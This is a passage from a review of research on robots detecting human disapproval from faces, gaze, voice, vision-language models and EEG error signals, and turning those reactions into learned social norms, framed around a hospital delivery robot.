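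The same doubt applies to the 93.5% accuracy reported in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025), which trained a separate model for each of 26 people. Each person had talked to a robot that failed three times. Liu and colleagues labelled all frames before the first failure "no error" and all those after it "error", shuffled them, and trained on most of them. Anything that changed during the conversation, such as the person's posture, would have helped the model tell the two apart. When they trained on reactions to the first failure and tested on reactions to the later ones, accuracy fell to 74%. That figure is a better guide to how accurately a robot could detect its errors from the reactions of someone it knows.

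A ward robot could perhaps learn the faces of the nurses it works with every day. But it would meet most visitors only once, and could not expect them to put on a neckband and copy facial movements first. Cultural differences in expression may make strangers' faces even harder to read.

### Where people look

Gaze can itself be a reaction. In 2018, Aronson and Admoni proposed using it to detect errors while a person and a robot handle objects together. Peacock and colleagues later trained a simple statistical model on people's eye movements, and it detected failures accurately within a few seconds. In tasks like these, people have to watch what their hands or the robot are doing, so a change in where they look stands out. The three people in the corridor are looking at one another, and will probably glance at anything that moves between them, whether or not they disapprove of it.

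Gaze may be more useful to the delivery robot for identifying what caused a reaction. Stiber and colleagues recommend this use in their coffee-robot study, and add that gaze and leaning in could show which object had gone wrong. They did not build or test such a system, and their recordings suggest that it would be difficult, because people used their phones in 38% of the visits and the phones often hid their faces.

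The robot also has to estimate from a distance where somebody is looking. At four metres, an error of ten degrees moves the estimated point by about 70 centimetres, enough to confuse a look at the robot with a look at a trolley beside it. A person can also look at the robot while frowning about what her colleague has just told her. Gaze is therefore better for ruling out the robot as the cause of a frown than for showing that it was the cause. If someone frowns at her phone, the robot can probably ignore the frown.

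### Voice and hesitation

A voice can convey disapproval when the face is turned away. According to Bremers and colleagues, a 2021 study by Kontogiorgos and colleagues combined measurements of the voice and face to detect when a robot had failed in a conversation, with up to 77% accuracy. The models were hard to transfer to new situations and had difficulty telling one type of failure from another.

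People's speech also changes after repeated failures. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues analysed, people at first seemed confused and adjusted how they spoke. Later, some raised their eyebrows, pursed their lips, sounded impatient or hesitated before answering. The best model for detecting whether any failure had occurred used only the face. The best model for telling the first, second and third failures apart used both face and voice, and was right 90% of the time. This suggests that the voice helps show how fed up a person is, although each model was again trained and tested on the same person, with frames from the same conversations.

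A robot can easily time the silence after it has spoken, but that silence is a sign of hesitation only when it is the other person's turn to speak. The people in the corridor aren't expected to answer the robot, so there is no pause to time. The robot could listen for a sigh or a change of tone, but their talk would mostly be about something else, and a ward is noisy.

Results from conversation may not carry over to physical work either. *RFM-HRI* (2026) presents a dataset of reactions to a medical robot that fails while fetching items. It notes that the trip planning and debates in the 2025 competition differ substantially from urgent medical tasks.

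### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in words. It might avoid some of the problems above because it needs no training on a particular set of reactions and could take the situation into account, including who was talking to whom. Test results so far are not encouraging.

Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, used recordings of a robot telling stories with people in their homes. Models had to label each segment as a social error, social competence or "none". Annotators had marked the first two kinds, and an equal number of segments they had left unmarked served as "none". No other test here comes closer to testing norms. Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, Google's model for robots, was right 29.6% of the time from the transcript alone and 31.1% with a still image added. Choosing at random would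 give 33%. GPT-4o-mini had scored 26% from the transcript and 20% with video added.

Both models tended to label the robot competent when nothing noteworthy had happened. A delivery robot with the same bias would mistake a blank face for approval. On a different task, naming the social quality at issue, such as engagement, Gemini Robotics-ER scored 34% with the image and 38% without it.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and Weiner and Korpan did not test the strongest general models of 2026, which may do better. Their test also required models to judge the robot's conduct, mostly from what it and the person had said, rather than detect disapproval. A low score might therefore come from poor judgement of manners, not of faces.

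*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) comes closer to reading behaviour. When somebody came near a robot or looked at it, the robot called a model to describe what the person was doing, then used the description to decide whether to approach. An experienced robot operator checked the output. The model handled 14 of 17 calls correctly when distance triggered them. When gaze triggered them, its description matched what the person did in 65 of 108 clips (60%). In rare cases there was no single right answer, since a steady look at a robot may be a welcome or just curiosity. The study involved no errors or norm violations, but a robot that misdescribes people's behaviour in 40% of gaze-triggered clips is poorly equipped to judge whether they disapprove.

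### Rare violations and false alarms

A much better detector would still mislead the delivery robot, because most of its trips break no norm. Suppose the robot crosses the corridor 1,000 times and breaks a norm on 20 of the crossings. Its detector catches 80% of the breaches, which is generous given how many people show no reaction, and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other crossings. The robot would get 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of its alerts would be right.

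In general, if b is the share of crossings with a breach, r the share of breaches that the detector catches and f the share of harmless crossings that set it off, then

share of alerts that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is also very small. The alert still raises the probability of a breach from 2% to 14%, but a robot that changed its route after every alert would usually do so when no breach had occurred.

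A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the robot miss more breaches. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 2% and the detection rate to 40%, the robot would get 8 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. About 29% of its alerts would be correct, and it would miss 12 of the 20 breaches.

Requiring two people to react looks more promising. If their reactions were independent, the detector would pick up both in 64% of breaches and wrongly detect disapproval from both in 1% of other crossings, giving about 13 correct alerts and 10 false ones. In their coffee-robot study, Stiber and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to signals that several members of a group share, but they found that when one member reacted, others often followed. If three people hear bad news and all frown as the robot goes by, it would count their frowns as three independent signs of disapproval.

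### Asking the person instead

A robot could also respond to an alert by asking the user whether something is wrong. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) tested a live system that does this with 28 people. The system tracks the user's speech and facial action units while the robot works. In one example, a user asks for a blue pipe and the robot picks up a green one. The user reacts, and the robot stops and asks, "Is everything going according to plan?" When the user says the colour was wrong, the robot apologises and corrects the mistake.

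The question is neutral, so a false alarm leads only to a short exchange. It also spares the robot the hardest part of the job. The robot uses the implicit reaction only to decide when to ask, and the user then says explicitly whether something went wrong and what it was. Stiber and colleagues note in their coffee-robot study that users view systems like this more favourably than ones that wait for a complaint. The 2025 paper gives no false-alarm rate, though, so it does not show how often the robot would stop and ask for no reason.

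The conditions were also much easier than in a corridor. A single user had just said what he wanted, was watching the robot and expected to talk to it. The robot could compare the answer with a definite request and stop without getting in anyone's way. The errors were technical failures, or at least failures to follow instructions, rather than norm violations.

The delivery robot has no request to check against, and the people it has annoyed are not its users. By the time the detector gives an alert, the robot has passed the group. It would have to turn round and interrupt the conversation again to ask its question, and with the invented figures above, it would do so without good reason on 98 of 114 occasions.

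## Can brain signals reveal disapproval that a face does not show?

Some people, like a few of the dance teachers, hardly react even when they know a robot is wrong. A camera can't detect disapproval that people don't show, so some researchers have looked for it in the brain's electrical activity. In the laboratory, they can tell more often than chance that a person has just seen a robot make an error. They have not shown that the signal means disapproval, and they have rarely compared it with the person's face. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies and lists the equipment each one used, and none of the lists includes a camera for filming faces.

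### What the electrodes record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small changes in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) explain that these voltages arise when many nerve cells receive signals at the same time. EEG shows to within milliseconds when something happens in the brain, but only roughly where.

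When people notice an error, their own or someone else's, the voltage over the front and middle of the head usually dips and then rises. This change is called the error-related potential, or ErrP. Poole and Lee put the dip between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the error and the rise between 200 and 500. Researchers believe the ErrP comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people monitor how well things are going. People don't produce the ErrP deliberately, so it counts as implicit feedback, although Poole and Lee reserve that term for social cues such as faces and tone of voice.

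The dip and rise stand out only in an average over many events, because other brain activity and electrical noise largely hide them in a single event. A robot has to work with single events, since it needs feedback on what it has just done. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, found that whether a robot had acted correctly explained only about 4% of the variation in voltage at the top of the head, even at the most informative moment.

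Researchers call the program that sorts single events into errors and non-errors a decoder. Ehrlich and Cheng took the half second from 100 to 600 milliseconds after each robot action began and divided it into nine overlapping windows. They then averaged the voltage in each window at each of 27 electrodes, which gave 243 numbers per action. Their decoder multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

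score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₄₃x₂₄₃ + b

If the score falls on one side of zero, the decoder reports an error. Calibration finds the weights w and the constant b from actions already marked as right or wrong. Ehrlich and Cheng repeatedly calibrated the decoder on nine tenths of a person's recordings and tested it on the remaining tenth. Their test results therefore show how well it classifies new actions of the same kind, watched by the same person on the same day.

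### From correcting robots to training them

*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) used the error-related potential (ErrP) to correct a robot that was sorting objects. A person watched the robot begin to move towards its choice, and if the decoder found an ErrP, the robot changed its selection. Many earlier studies had used simulated robots, or robots that did not act on the signal.

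A later system that Achanccaray and colleagues describe let a person supervise a robot choosing where to drill. When the robot detected an ErrP, it waited for the person to correct it with a hand gesture, which it read from their arm muscles. The robot reached the right target 97.3% of the time, although the ErrP decoder was right only about 54% of the time in the two people who tested it. Most of the robot's success presumably came from the gestures, which are explicit feedback.

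Also in 2017, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used the ErrP as a reward for a robot learning what a person's gestures meant. An ErrP from the person signalled that the robot's action didn't match the gesture. To calibrate the decoder, the researchers first showed people videos of a simulated robot that got 11% of its actions wrong. In later versions of the experiment, according to Achanccaray and colleagues, the decoder was right about 87% of the time, and robots learned better when their decoders worked better.

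Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted to reduce how long people had to watch a program to train it. Five people watched it play simple grid games, such as finding the way through a maze. In the first design, the program needed a brain response to every move it made while learning. In the second, people watched a limited number of games beforehand, and the program used their responses to learn a reward that it could then apply without further feedback. Xu and colleagues report that brain feedback made learning 2.25 times as fast, that the second design cut the number of responses needed by about 76%, and that a decoder calibrated on one game worked on another.

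Xu and colleagues also tested key presses as an alternative to brain signals, with people recruited online. When the program moved every 1.5 seconds, they correctly marked 42% of its wrong moves, and when it moved every half second, only 14%. Xu and colleagues conclude that brain signals are the better source of feedback. The comparison is uneven because the brain signals came from five laboratory volunteers, while the key presses came from anonymous paid workers, many of whom answered less than half the time. Still, using error-related potentials (ErrPs) avoids the difficulty of reliably pressing a key twice a second.

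In each of these experiments, the person watching knew the right answer, either which gesture they had seen or where the exit of the maze was. Nobody had to decide whether the robot was being rude.

### A robot that looks the wrong way

Ehrlich and Cheng came closer to social behaviour, because their robot, Nao, made movements that resembled glances. Nao sat in front of a screen, facing the participant. A white square appeared to the left, to the right or at the top, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key as fast as possible. Nao then turned its head towards the square or, in a wrong trial, somewhere else. It made errors in 20% of the trials in half of the blocks and in 50% of the trials in the other half. For comparison, each person did the same task with a cursor that moved towards the square or away from it. Thirteen people took part, and Ehrlich and Cheng analysed eleven,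 with 500 trials each for the robot and the cursor.

The decoder was 90.6% accurate for the cursor but only 69.0% accurate for the robot. For the robot, it caught 66% of errors and wrongly reported an error after 29% of correct actions. Its accuracy was above 75% for four people and below 65% for three, one of whom was close to chance. Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that a moving robot head is harder to take in than a moving square. If so, a robot driving along a busy corridor would probably be even harder to take in.

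Even 69% may overstate the decoder's ability to detect disapproval of the action itself. About a third of a second after the head began to turn, a green or red frame appeared around the square to show whether the action had been correct. The decoder used voltages from up to 600 milliseconds after the turn began, so it may partly have detected people's response to the frame. The frame can't explain the whole result, because the voltages for right and wrong actions differed most clearly at 263 milliseconds, before it appeared. Still, the decoder might do worse in a hospital corridor, where there would be no frame.

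A decoder calibrated on the cursor worked badly on the robot. It was 68% accurate but caught only 35% of the robot's errors. About two thirds of the actions were correct, so always answering "correct" would have scored 67%. Ehrlich and Cheng advise recalibrating a decoder before reusing it on a new task. Xu and colleagues' success with different games doesn't contradict this, since all their games involved small shapes moving on a screen.

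In the earlier example of a delivery robot that makes 1,000 corridor crossings and commits 20 breaches, a decoder as good as Ehrlich and Cheng's would catch about 13 of the breaches. It would also raise about 288 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right.

In a follow-up game, Nao looked towards one of three objects and a person guessed which one it had chosen. The decoder detected, with about 82% accuracy, when the person noticed a mismatch, and the robot adjusted its gaze. According to Achanccaray and colleagues, correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 trials. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, another review, describes this as mutual adaptation, because the person was learning the robot's habits too. The pair ended up with a shared convention about what a look meant, which is closer to a norm than anything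 else in these experiments. But a person who guessed wrong had no reason to think that the robot ought to have looked elsewhere.

### A graded reward for a simulated arm

A decoder doesn't have to give a yes or no. It can also estimate the probability p that the person has just perceived an error. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this into a reward of 1 − p, so that a decoder in doubt gives a middling reward instead of a wrong verdict. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, subtracted p from 0.5 instead, so that a likely error lowers the total:

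total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

Here α sets how much the brain signal counts. In both studies a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a goal without hitting anything around it. The task reward covered only success and collisions. Kim, Shin and Lee also trained an arm with a more detailed, hand-designed reward that measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path.

| What the reward included | Success rate in Kim, Shin and Lee, last third of training | Success rate in Kim, Shin and Jang |
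|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 22% |
| Success, collisions and closeness to an ideal path | 54% | not tested |
| Success, collisions and decoded brain signals | 39% | 37% with α = 0.3; 14% with α = 0.5 |

The results varied widely from run to run. The two studies also differ on how much weight to give the brain signal. Kim, Shin and Lee got the best results with the largest weight they tried, 0.7, but in the other study a weight of 0.5 did worse than using no brain signal.

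However, both studies replayed brain signals that Ehrlich and Cheng had recorded from people watching Nao turn its head, rather than from people watching the arm. Kim, Shin and Lee present the signals as a way to convey people's unspoken preference for keeping clear of obstacles, but the 12 people who supplied them had seen no obstacles and expressed no such preference.

Neither paper explains how the researchers matched the recordings to the arm's movements. Perhaps a program played an "error" recording whenever the arm moved badly. In that case the program evaluated the arm, and the brain signals only added noise. Kim, Shin and Jang write that the recordings streamed in sequence. If this is literally true, the reward was unrelated to the arm's movements, and something else must explain why the arm learned faster. Training another arm on the same recordings in shuffled order would help settle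 this, but neither paper reports such a test. At best, the studies show that an arm can learn from a reward as unreliable as a brain decoder's.

The decoders' reported accuracy is also hard to interpret. They were right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, after calibration only on the other eleven participants. Ehrlich and Cheng got lower accuracy on the robot task, even with each person's own data. But if the new studies kept the original mix of right and wrong actions, always answering "correct" would score almost 70%.

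### Surprise or disapproval?

The main objection to using ErrPs to learn norms is that they may follow anything unexpected. The robot's errors in these experiments were usually rare as well as unwanted. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the robot erred in 20% to 35% of trials. Rare events produce their own brain response, the P300, which is a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after the event. The P300 is larger for rarer events and overlaps in time with the rise in an ErrP. A decoder calibrated on rare errors may therefore learn partly to detect rarity.

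Several experiments support the objection. Achanccaray and colleagues report that a robot arm set off ErrPs when it stopped unexpectedly, though stopping is often the most considerate thing a robot can do. In *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring*, 12 people held a tablet with a human or robot partner and guided a ball round a track on it. The experiment sometimes pushed the ball off course, which was neither partner's fault. Brain responses were stronger with the robot than with the human, so their strength depends on more than the error itself. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* describes ErrPs as responses to "unusual" actions, which could include pleasant surprises as well as offences.

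Expecting a robot to do something can mean predicting that it will or thinking that it should. Hospital staff may predict that the delivery robot will drive between them, because it does so every morning, and still think the norm is to go round. Their surprise depends on what they predict, so after a few weeks the robot's rudeness might produce hardly any ErrP, although they still disapproved of it. If the robot then stopped one morning to let them finish talking, their surprise might produce a large ErrP, and the robot would learn not to wait.

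None of the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed staged a norm violation. Mu and colleagues compared brain responses to norm violations across cultures, but no robot took part. *Continuous ErrP detections* (Kim, Maurus and colleagues, 2022) tested a kind of social failure, in which a simulated robot announced one choice and pointed at another. People could notice this mismatch without disapproving of it. Ehrlich and Cheng leave open whether their results extend to a robot that does the right thing at an inappropriate moment, or to cases where the judgement depends on the person. A robot driving through a conversation on its way to the ward is such a case.

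To separate surprise from disapproval, an experiment would have to vary them independently. People could watch one robot that usually goes round groups and sometimes cuts through, and another that does the reverse. An ErrP that followed the rare behaviour in both cases would indicate surprise, while one that followed cutting through in both would be evidence of something like disapproval. Ehrlich and Cheng included a partial test, blocks with 50% errors in which wrong turns were as common as right ones, but did not report those blocks separately.

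A robot can use the error-related potential (ErrP) even if it doesn't mean disapproval. The robot could detect disapproval from another signal, such as a frown or a complaint, and use the ErrP to work out which action caused it. Faces are a poor guide to which action it was, because visible reactions can come many seconds after an error, as they did with the coffee robot. The brain's response to Nao's wrong turns was clearest after about a quarter of a second. Most norm violations are also surprising at first, so an ErrP is at least a reason to look more closely. Combining the signals works well for expressive people, but when a person shows nothing, the robot has only the ErrP and can't tell whether they are offended or merely startled.

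### Who would wear the electrodes?

Ehrlich and Cheng's participants sat in a quiet room wearing an electrode cap, with extra electrodes near their eyes to correct for blinking. Recording calibration data for one task took about 25 minutes. The researchers call the equipment cumbersome, expensive and sensitive, but note that a person's ErrPs in the same task can stay stable for up to 600 days, so a regular user might not need to recalibrate often. Meyer, Mangalore and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Pilot Study on ErrPs for Different Usage Conditions*, also consider most current systems impractical for everyday use because they take long to set up and restrict movement. They tried a mobile device on people wearing a powered exoskeleton that malfunctioned.

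Better headsets would not solve every problem. Muscles produce electrical signals too, so walking, talking and even frowning disturb the recording. Decoding also requires the time at which the person saw the error. Ehrlich and Cheng fitted Nao's head with a light and a sensor to time the start of each turn, and the participants were already looking at the robot. But a person in a corridor may notice the robot as it approaches, when it brushes past, or only afterwards.

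Attention also affects ErrPs. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one experiment in which mental arithmetic weakened people's ErrPs while they worked with a robot arm, and another in which the responses shrank as some participants grew bored. A nurse working out a dose while the robot passes might show nothing on her face and little in her EEG.

Some people could reasonably wear the equipment. In one reviewed system, a user steered a simulated smart wheelchair, which planned a new route when its approach to an obstacle triggered an ErrP in the user. Such a user would benefit directly and might have difficulty correcting the chair in other ways. *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes putting electrodes in factory safety helmets and points out that employers can enforce helmet use. Robots on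 the factory floor would then receive live estimates of every worker's stress and reactions, which are neural data of a kind that some laws now protect.

Bystanders in a hospital don't wear electrodes. The most a hospital could do is follow Xu and colleagues' second design, in which volunteers wearing electrodes watch examples beforehand and the robot then works without brain signals. The volunteers could watch films of the robot passing through corridors, and the robot could learn from their responses which of its movements people object to. But it would be simpler for the researchers to pause the film and ask the volunteers whether the robot was rude.

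## How does a robot turn a reaction into a change in behaviour?

Once the delivery robot has detected a frown and has good reason to think the frown was about its drive through the gap, it still has to change its behaviour. Researchers have tried two approaches. In the first, the robot treats the reaction as a reward, or as evidence about a reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. In the second, it treats the reaction as a sanction and infers a rule about what people forbid. Experiments with real people have mostly used the first approach, and they studied tasks or personal preferences rather than norms. Researchers have tested the second approach mainly in simulations, where the agents have no faces.

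### Keeping a comfortable distance

Robovie II, which adjusted its distance and eye contact to the person in front of it, is the early system closest to learning a social norm. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, modelled it on the way two people in conversation adjust both without thinking, to avoid discomfort. The design penalised the robot when the person shifted and rewarded it when they looked at its face, which it treated as a sign of comfort. Akalin and Loutfi instead describe the robot as trying to reduce both shifting and gazing.

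The robot learned by trying small variations. If it stood a metre away, it might try 90 centimetres and then 110, compare the rewards, and move its setting towards whichever had earned more. It simultaneously adjusted its gaze, speed and timing in the same way.

Keeping a proper distance is a norm in most places, and nobody had to tell Robovie that it stood too close. But it adapted to each person separately. Akalin and Loutfi count this as an advantage of reinforcement learning, since a robot can have a different policy for each user. It is a drawback for learning norms, because a norm is an expectation that people share. Robovie could infer little from one person's settings about how far to stand from a stranger, and the three people in the hospital corridor may all like different distances.

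### Waiting for a "go ahead" face

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had a program learn from its user's face which grip to use on an object, a problem that comes up with artificial hands. The user watched a simulation and pressed a button when the program did something wrong, which took away five points and sent the program back to the start. The program also received the positions of 23 landmarks around the user's eyebrows and mouth. It learned which expressions tended to come before a press, and then it often didn't need the button. When every object was new, the program needed about 137 presses to get through 15 objects, compared with 624 for a program without the face data.

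The comparison gave the face-reading program an advantage, because the other program identified objects only by number and had to learn each new one from scratch. The only user was also well trained and had been told to make simple, repeatable expressions, so the feedback was explicit even though it came through the face.

The program learned to keep switching grips until the user made a "go ahead" expression. It had no information about the object, so it couldn't have learned which grip suited which object. A delivery robot that learned in this way would drive up to every group and try one route after another until somebody looked pleased. It might offend few people, but it would not have learned any norm, and it would have no way to choose a route if nobody looked up.

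### Paying people to care about a taxi

Cui and colleagues wanted a robot to learn from people who were not trying to teach it. Their 2020 framework, EMPATHIC, starts from the standard description of reinforcement learning and adds the person:

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible situations and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that an action in one situation leads to another situation, d₀ describes the starting situations, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rᴴ is the person's reward function, which the robot never sees. Xᴴ is the set of possible observations of the person, such as video of their face, and Ξ gives the probability of each observation, given what the robot has done and what the person wants. The robot has to maximise its reward under Rᴴ.

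In the corridor example, Rᴴ would include a dislike of robots driving through conversations. Ξ would include the chance that someone with this dislike frowns, rather than turning away or carrying on talking. Nobody knows Ξ, so Cui and colleagues trained a program, which they call a reaction mapping, to infer the reward from the reaction.

EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, researchers choose a task whose rewards they know, make observers want the robot to succeed, film their reactions, and use the recordings to train a mapping from reactions to rewards. In the second, a person watches a robot do a task whose rewards it doesn't know, and the robot uses the mapping to estimate those rewards from the person's reactions.

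For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, each watched three sessions of a simulated taxi driving round an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The observers started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each session, and exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card at the end. They also chose their vehicle's appearance, which might make them care more. Cui and colleagues made the taxi drive erratically, sometimes heading for parked cars. They said they were recording the observers' reactions for research, but did not say that a machine would learn from them.

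The first stage was possible because the researchers knew from the payments what each observer wanted. Norms have no equivalent to these payments, so to train a mapping for disapproval, researchers would have to film people watching actions that those people agree are violations and care about. Losing a few dollars is also a poor substitute for feeling indignant, so a mapping that Cui and colleagues trained on such losses might not recognise the face of someone who finds a robot rude.

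### From a face to a belief

The reaction mapping uses measurements of facial muscles and head movements to estimate the probabilities that the taxi has just earned +6, −1 or −5. It receives no information about what the taxi did, so that researchers can use it with other robots and tasks.

The six researchers first tried to rank the three kinds of object by value themselves, by watching the observers' faces beside a version of the game with coloured masks over the objects. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order, −1 when every pair is reversed, and 0 on average for guesses. Their average scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.21, and only one of the six did significantly better than guessing. The faces therefore held enough information to rank the objects, but most of the researchers could not extract it. Several earlier systems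 had treated every smile as praise, but here smiles were the most common gesture and were not associated with gains or losses.

Because a single face is such weak evidence, the taxi combined many of them. Let m be a possible ranking of the three kinds of object, x a reaction, and q the event that the person reacted to. Each time the taxi hits something, it updates its belief in each ranking:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

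After each event, the taxi multiplies its belief in each ranking by how well that ranking fits the observer's reaction, then rescales the beliefs to add up to 100%. There are six possible rankings, so each starts with a probability of one sixth. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and the mapping uses the observer's face to give a 20% chance that this was worth +6, 50% that it was worth −1 and 30% that it was worth −5. The two rankings that value roadblocks at +6 fall to 10% each, the two that value them at −1 rise to 25% each, and the two that value them at −5 fall slightly to 15% each. After a second roadblock with the same reaction, the rankings with −1 stand at about 33% each and those with +6 at about 5% each. The taxi always follows a policy that suits the ranking that is currently most likely.

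The calculation treats every reaction as separate evidence, so ten scowls from somebody with a headache count ten times. The result also depends on the robot's starting beliefs. Cui and colleagues tried several, and the hardest to recover from was a 90% belief in a ranking that put passengers first but swapped the two penalties. If engineers gave the delivery robot a confident but slightly wrong idea of hospital manners, frowns might take a long time to correct it.

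Cui and colleagues first tested the mapping on sessions they had held back from the same 17 observers, where it ranked the objects significantly better than guessing. The taxi then learned live from ten new people, each watching one session. Because of the pandemic, these were unpaid friends of the researchers, watching at home. In nine sessions the taxi earned more than one that drove at random, and in seven it ended with the highest probability on a ranking that leads to optimal behaviour. Two of the six possible rankings do so, because they put passengers first. A taxi that picked a ranking at random would therefore succeed about one time in three, and would succeed seven or more times out of ten only about 2% of the time. The result is probably not luck, but it is small, and the probability that passengers were best came close to 1 in only three sessions.

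In the third test, 14 of the original observers watched a real robot arm sort rubbish. The arm earned $2 for each can it recycled and lost $1 for anything else it put in the bin. The mapping, trained only on the taxi, scored the observers' faces during eight different arm movements. Averaged over the observers, its scores ranked the movements in close to the true order (τ = 0.70). However, all eight averages were positive, from 0.045 to 0.163, so they did not identify which movements were bad. To detect that it has broken a norm, a robot also needs a dividing line between good and bad scores. All three tests measured task rewards, and none involved a norm.

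### Working out which action it was

The taxi also had to work out which event a reaction was responding to (the credit assignment problem). Cui and colleagues found that reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some began early because people saw a crash coming. Frowning and nodding most often began about a second and a half after the event. The researchers used an automatic search to choose the stretch of video that the mapping should use for each event, which resulted in one that starts at the event and lasts at most about 3.6 seconds. The mapping attributes anything the person's face does in that time to that event.

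A fixed window works when events are far apart and people react quickly. It would miss the slower reactions of the coffee robot's customers, and in a corridor it could contain several actions, such as a beep, a turn and the drive through the gap. Cui and colleagues tried to train a mapping on every step the taxi took, rather than only on pickups and crashes, but it failed. They attribute the failure to consecutive steps having almost identical video but different correct answers.

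The mapping therefore depends on a list of events worth reacting to, which somebody has to draw up in advance. If the delivery robot's list contains "passed between people" but not "hummed loudly", the robot will attribute frowns about the humming to whatever listed event happened nearby.

For the sorting arm, the window was too short because people reacted to the whole movement of picking up an object and placing it, so Cui and colleagues averaged the scores over each complete movement. A delivery robot could do the same for each crossing of the corridor and compare many crossings. But if it always beeps before it passes between people, it can't tell from their frowns whether they dislike the beep or the passing, so it would have to try one without the other.

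Reinforcement learning normally involves trying things out. Akalin and Loutfi describe a common method in which the robot usually does what has worked best but occasionally picks an action at random. To discover a norm this way, the robot must sometimes break it. An extra collision does no harm in a taxi simulation, but the delivery robot would be experimenting on visitors, some of whom have just had bad news.

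A person may also be reacting to something the robot didn't cause. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) filmed 194 people through their webcams while they played the video game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner, which came to help early in one game and late in the other. Adding nonverbal signals to the players' survey answers helped the researchers predict which kind of help each person preferred. But in Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a player who suddenly looked confused and upset. Her face alone suggested that the partner had done something wrong, but the game showed that an alien had just hit her spaceship and she had lost a life for the first time.

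EMPATHIC's mapping uses only the face, so it would have attributed the player's reaction to her partner if the partner had done anything notable at that moment. Because the mapping ignores the situation, researchers can transfer it from a taxi to a robot arm, but it also makes this kind of mistake easily. Brain signals could narrow down the timing, but they would not have distinguished the player's own accident from a mistake by her partner.

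### Combining reactions with requests and actions

Candon told Robohub that she began her doctorate hoping to learn from implicit feedback alone, but gave this up because it was so hard. Her later work combines implicit and explicit feedback, though busy people rarely give the explicit kind. When she and her colleagues put a small Nao robot beside players and invited them to rate its help during the game, the players were too occupied to say much, so the researchers had Nao remind them. Reminders about becoming a better team did not produce more feedback than reminders about making Nao a better teammate, but they left people feeling better about the feedback they gave.

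*Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) proposes that a robot use a person's implicit reaction to decide when to ask, as the robot that fetched the wrong pipe did. *REACT* (2024) provides two datasets that contain both people's reactions to robots and their deliberate ratings over time, so researchers can check how well the reactions predict the ratings.

More recent work by the same group looks away from the face altogether. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people assemble pizzas with a robot that passed them ingredients. People could press a button for "good job" or "bad job", and the robot also learned from what they did with the food. It assumed that a person chooses actions according to

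P(a) ∝ exp(β × reward of a)

where the reward includes both finishing the pizza and the person's preferences, such as whether the cheese goes on top. The number β describes how reliably people act on what they want. If β is 0 they act at random, and if it is large they nearly always take the best action. Each thing a person does counts as evidence that they preferred it to the alternatives, and each button press counts as evidence about the robot's last action. The robot then looks for the preferences that make all of this most likely. In simulations, combining the two kinds of feedback gave better estimates, and tests with real users showed a similar trend.

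The delivery robot could use the same idea without reading faces. If nearly everyone who comes down the corridor walks round people who are talking, their routes are evidence of the norm, and the robot will see far more of these routes than frowns. However, the method assumes that the same preferences govern the person's actions and the robot's. That is reasonable for preferences about cheese, but in a hospital, a doctor may walk through a conversation with a quick apology, and people may not accept the same from a delivery robot. The robot would need some disapproval, or an instruction, to learn where the norms for robots differ from those for people.

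### Inferring a rule from sanctions

Savarimuthu and colleagues developed norm identification, a method that lets simulated agents infer norms from sanctions without turning the sanctions into rewards. An agent records what others do and, whenever it sees one of them sanction another, collects the events that came just before. It then looks for events that recur, much as a supermarket looks for products that customers often buy together. If littering in a simulated park often precedes a sanction, "do not litter" becomes a candidate norm. The agent asks another agent whether the norm exists, and it can drop the norm later if the evidence for it disappears.

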